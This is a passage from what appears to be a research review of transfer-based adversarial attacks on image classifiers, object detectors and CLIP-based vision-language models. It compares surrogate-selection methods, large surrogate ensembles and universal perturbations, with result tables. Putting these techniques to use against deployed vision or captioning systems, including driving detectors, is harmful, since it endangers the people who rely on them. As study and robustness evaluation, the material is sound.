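Maho and colleagues proposed choosing a surrogate for each image $x$ with a score called FiT:

$$\text{FiT}(s,t,x) = \text{ModSim}(s,t) \times \text{TransQ}(s,x).$$

ModSim measures how similar the surrogate and the target are. The attacker submits 200 ordinary images to the target and compares its answers with the surrogate's, using a method developed to detect stolen models. More images brought no further benefit. TransQ measures the quality of the adversarial example and needs no queries to the target. The attacker tries the example on the other models in their collection and takes the inverse of the average distance needed to fool them.

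Suppose surrogate A's perturbation fools three other models at distances of 5, 10 and 15, while surrogate B's perturbation needs a distance of 20 to fool each of them. TransQ is then 0.1 for A and 0.05 for B. If ModSim is 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, the FiT scores are 0.03 for A and 0.035 for B. The attacker picks B because its greater similarity to the target outweighs its weaker perturbation.

The table gives average transferability scores for the DI, TAIG and DWP attacks. The last column is for DI using three surrogates at once.

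| How the attacker chooses | DI | TAIG | DWP | DI, three surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.72 | 0.43 |
| ModSim only | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.39 | 0.59 |
| TransQ only | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| FiT | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Best possible choice | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

For DI with one surrogate, FiT closed 82% of the gap between a random choice and the best one, and TransQ alone closed 79%, so the 200 queries added little. ModSim may contribute less because two models can agree on clean images without sharing fragile patterns, and because their agreement is the same in both directions, whereas transfer often isn't.

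A good surrogate isn't enough if the attack is unsuitable. Even with a surrogate selected using FiT, ordinary PGD scored −0.01, about the same as the attack that uses no surrogate.

FiT doesn't solve the no-box case, because ModSim needs the target's answers. TransQ doesn't need them, so a no-box attacker could use it alone, but the experiment gave that attacker two advantages. It assumed the attacker could find the shortest distance that fools the target, which takes a few more queries for each image. And all the models were ImageNet classifiers, so the attacker's collection represented the target well. Such a collection may not exist for a classifier of private photographs.

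If most of the networks in the collection were trained on ImageNet, TransQ would probably give CLIP a low score. That score would be appropriate for attacking another ImageNet network, but misleading for the segmentation models in the previous section, where CLIP was the better surrogate.

An attacker who can query the target can also adjust the weight given to each surrogate during the attack. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) combined 20 surrogates and changed their weights according to the target's responses, needing an average of three queries for a successful targeted attack. Evaluators can use this method as a demanding test, but it too requires access to the target.

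### Choosing surrogates that differ

An attacker can't compute gradient alignment with a hidden target, only between surrogates. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, used alignment between surrogates to choose a varied set of object detectors. They computed the average cosine similarity between the gradients of every pair in a pool of detectors and started with the least similar pair. At each step, they added the detector whose highest similarity to any detector already in the set was lowest.

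Suppose the set has two members. Candidate X has cosines of 0.3 and 0 with them, and candidate Y has 0.2 with both. The method adds Y, even though X is less similar on average, because X is more similar to one member than Y is to either.

The attacks were surface patterns for vehicles, tested mainly in a driving simulator. Attacks built on Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, two closely related detectors, transferred much worse than attacks built on more varied pairs. Transfer improved as the set grew from two models to four. A fifth added very little, which Liu, Wang and colleagues attributed to its gradients overlapping with those of the first four. They also warned that surrogates with very different gradients can pull the perturbation in conflicting directions.

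However, the targets were the models left over in the same pool. When the selection stops, each leftover model is at least as similar to some member of the set as the last model added was when it joined. This guarantees that the set covers those targets fairly well, but not that it covers a target from outside the pool. An attacker who built a varied set from ImageNet classifiers could still miss the patterns that a CLIP-based target uses.

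Low similarity is useful only between surrogates that are used together. Attacks made on the transformer-based Swin-T alone transferred better to convolutional detectors than attacks made on the convolutional YOLOv3. Despite its different architecture, Swin-T had gradients more similar to those of the target detectors.

### Using as many surrogates as possible

An attacker can use every available surrogate instead of choosing carefully among them. Most earlier studies used fewer than five because each one adds computation at every step. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this extra computation by drawing a few surrogates at random from a larger collection at each step. The study used 20 convolutional ImageNet networks and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows success rates averaged over eight attack techniques and eight targets, and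 the success rate of one of those techniques against a vision transformer, ViT-B.

| Surrogates used | Average success | Success on ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| The same 4 at every step | 82.4% | 54.7% |
| 4 drawn from 20 at each step | 90.9% | 77.3% |
| All 20 at every step | 95.2% | 85.5% |

Drawing four surrogates at a time gave about two thirds of the benefit of using all 20, with a fifth of the computation. Transfer to ViT-B improved even though none of the surrogates was a transformer. Some of what stops a convolutional network's perturbation from working on a transformer must therefore be specific to the individual network, since other convolutional networks can correct it.

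When Yang, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of surrogates from 4 to 40, success rose quickly up to about 20 models and more slowly after that. Mixing architecture families also helped. With one attack technique, four surrogates from a single family had average success rates between 65.6% and 76.5%, depending on the family, while four from different families reached 78.5%.

Optimising the selection of surrogates didn't help. The attack used two of the 20 surrogates at each of its ten steps, and it succeeded 85.5% of the time when they were drawn at random without repetition, compared with 83.0% when the selection was optimised. Ten draws of two without repetition use every model exactly once, so covering the whole collection seems to have mattered more than finding the best models.

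Maho and colleagues reached a different conclusion. Against one target, three surrogates chosen with FiT scored 0.56, while 20 random ones scored 0.47, and using more than five brought negligible gains. But FiT had information about the target that the optimised selection lacked. The two studies also measured different things. A large ensemble could raise success at 16/255, which allows large perturbations, without finding the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake. The FiT comparison is also weaker evidence because it covers one target, while the other results are averages over eight.

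Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, also found that adding surrogates improves transfer to ordinary classifiers, defended models and models that answer questions about images. This is compatible with the slowdown at about 20, since each addition can help less than the one before.

### Sixty-four CLIP encoders

*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to CLIP. Like UnivIntruder, the attack uses a universal perturbation, here with a budget of 12/255. It lowers the cosine similarity between each image's clean and perturbed embeddings. Each step uses 4, 8 or 16 encoders from a collection of 16, 32 or 64 CLIP encoders.

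The selection rule favours encoders that the pattern hasn't yet fooled. Each encoder $i$ has the score

$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $R_i$ is a running average of the cosine, $n_i$ is the number of times the attack has used that encoder, and $n$ is the total for all encoders. A high $R_i$ means that the pattern has barely moved the encoder's embeddings. The second term stops the attack from neglecting encoders it has rarely tried. After 1,000 selections, an encoder with an average cosine of 0.9 and 100 uses scores about 1.27. One with a cosine of 0.5 and 10 uses scores about 1.68, so the attack tries it first even though the pattern seems to fool it better.

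The table shows the percentage of clean performance that the targets lost. The zero-shot results are averages over nine CLIP encoders, none of them in the attacker's collection. The captioning results are for two systems on MSCOCO photographs.

| Surrogates | Zero-shot, eight datasets | Zero-shot, ImageNet | BLIP-2 captions | LLaVA captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One CLIP encoder | 48.4 | 31.2 | 18.9 | 9.4 |
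| 16 encoders | 69.2 | 56.0 | 44.8 | 21.0 |
| 32 encoders | 73.6 | 62.8 | 52.9 | 24.2 |
| 64 encoders | 75.6 | 63.4 | 64.1 | 29.6 |

The best existing universal attack scored 51.6 on the eight datasets. Most of the zero-shot improvement came with the first 16 encoders, much as with the ImageNet networks. But the larger collections also contain larger models, so model size increases along with the number of models. The 64 encoders are also less varied than 64 separate models would be, because three pairs each appear to be one model saved an epoch apart.

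Huang and colleagues tested the selection rule with 16 encoders. The full rule scored 69.2%, a simpler rule that also favours unfooled encoders scored 69.0%, and random selection scored 66.9%. Random selection gives 18.5 of the 20.8 points that the full rule gains over a single encoder, which suggests that access to many encoders matters far more than the rule for choosing among them. Huang and colleagues instead concluded that favouring unfooled encoders is the main reason for the attack's success.

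The loss matters as well, because adding surrogates doesn't help if the attack can't exploit what they share. Combining the 16 encoders with the loss from ETU, an existing universal attack on CLIP, gave an average of 48.2%, slightly below the 49.8% that ETU achieved with one encoder.

### Were any targets outside the CLIP family?

All the results come from targets in the CLIP family. Five of the nine encoders come from OpenAI and four from other developers, including one SigLIP model, and all were trained to match images with captions. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA use OpenAI's CLIP encoder, while BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 use EVA-CLIP, a later variant. Huang and colleagues also attacked two adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders, whose performance fell by only 13.4% and 6.6% on average. The claim that these perturbations transfer across models and tasks is therefore well supported for systems with related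 encoders or a shared training method, but untested for ordinary classifiers.

The comparison also includes transfer in the opposite direction, from ImageNet classifiers to CLIP. Meta-UAP, an existing attack, used a DenseNet-121, a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 as surrogates, and its pattern reduced the CLIP targets' performance by 50.8%, slightly more than the 48.4% for a single CLIP encoder. Belonging to the same family as the targets therefore gave the single encoder no clear advantage. The attacks differ and may not have used the same budget, so this doesn't show that ImageNet networks are equally good surrogates for CLIP.

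### What averaging removes

This is most likely because much of a single encoder's perturbation exploits patterns specific to that encoder. Suppose every CLIP encoder's gradient is the sum of three perpendicular parts: one of length 1 shared by all image models, one of length 2 shared by the CLIP family, and one of length 3 specific to the encoder. Suppose also that the specific parts of different encoders are perpendicular to each other. Averaging the gradients of $N$ encoders leaves the shared parts unchanged and shrinks the specific part to length $3/\sqrt{N}$.

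A CLIP target has the same three kinds of part. Let the gradient of a target outside the family have only the part of length 1 that all models share and a peculiar part of length 3. The cosines between the averaged gradient and the target's are then

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{14}\,\sqrt{5+9/N}} \quad\text{(CLIP target)}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{5+9/N}} \quad\text{(other target)}.$$

| Encoders averaged | Cosine with a CLIP target | Cosine with another target |
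|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| 64 | 0.59 | 0.14 |

The lengths are invented, but the pattern resembles the one in the experiments, with large gains at first and small ones after 16. Averaging raises both cosines by about 65%. The cosine for the outside target stays low because averaging removes only what the encoders don't share and leaves the part common to the CLIP family.

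The appearance of the perturbations gives some support to this explanation. Huang and colleagues found that their patterns looked like buildings, more clearly so as they used more encoders. When they instead used four CLIP encoders fine-tuned on satellite photographs, the pattern looked like satellite imagery, even when they computed it on ImageNet pictures. The patterns that survive averaging seem to reflect the encoders' common training data. But people can't reliably tell a pattern's effect from its appearance. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 often classified the altered pictures of food and scenes as something related to cheese.

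As with UnivIntruder, transfer improved even though CLIP's margins didn't widen. But ImageNet classifiers also transferred better in groups, so patterns peculiar to each encoder don't by themselves explain why CLIP does worse than a ResNet-50. Either these patterns or the ones CLIP encoders share would have to have a larger effect than their equivalents in ImageNet networks. To test which, one could attack ordinary classifiers with one CLIP encoder, with 16, and with equal numbers of ImageNet networks. If CLIP's disadvantage shrank as the groups grew, it would be mostly due to the patterns peculiar to each encoder. If it stayed the same, the cause would more likely be something all CLIP encoders share, such as training on captions.
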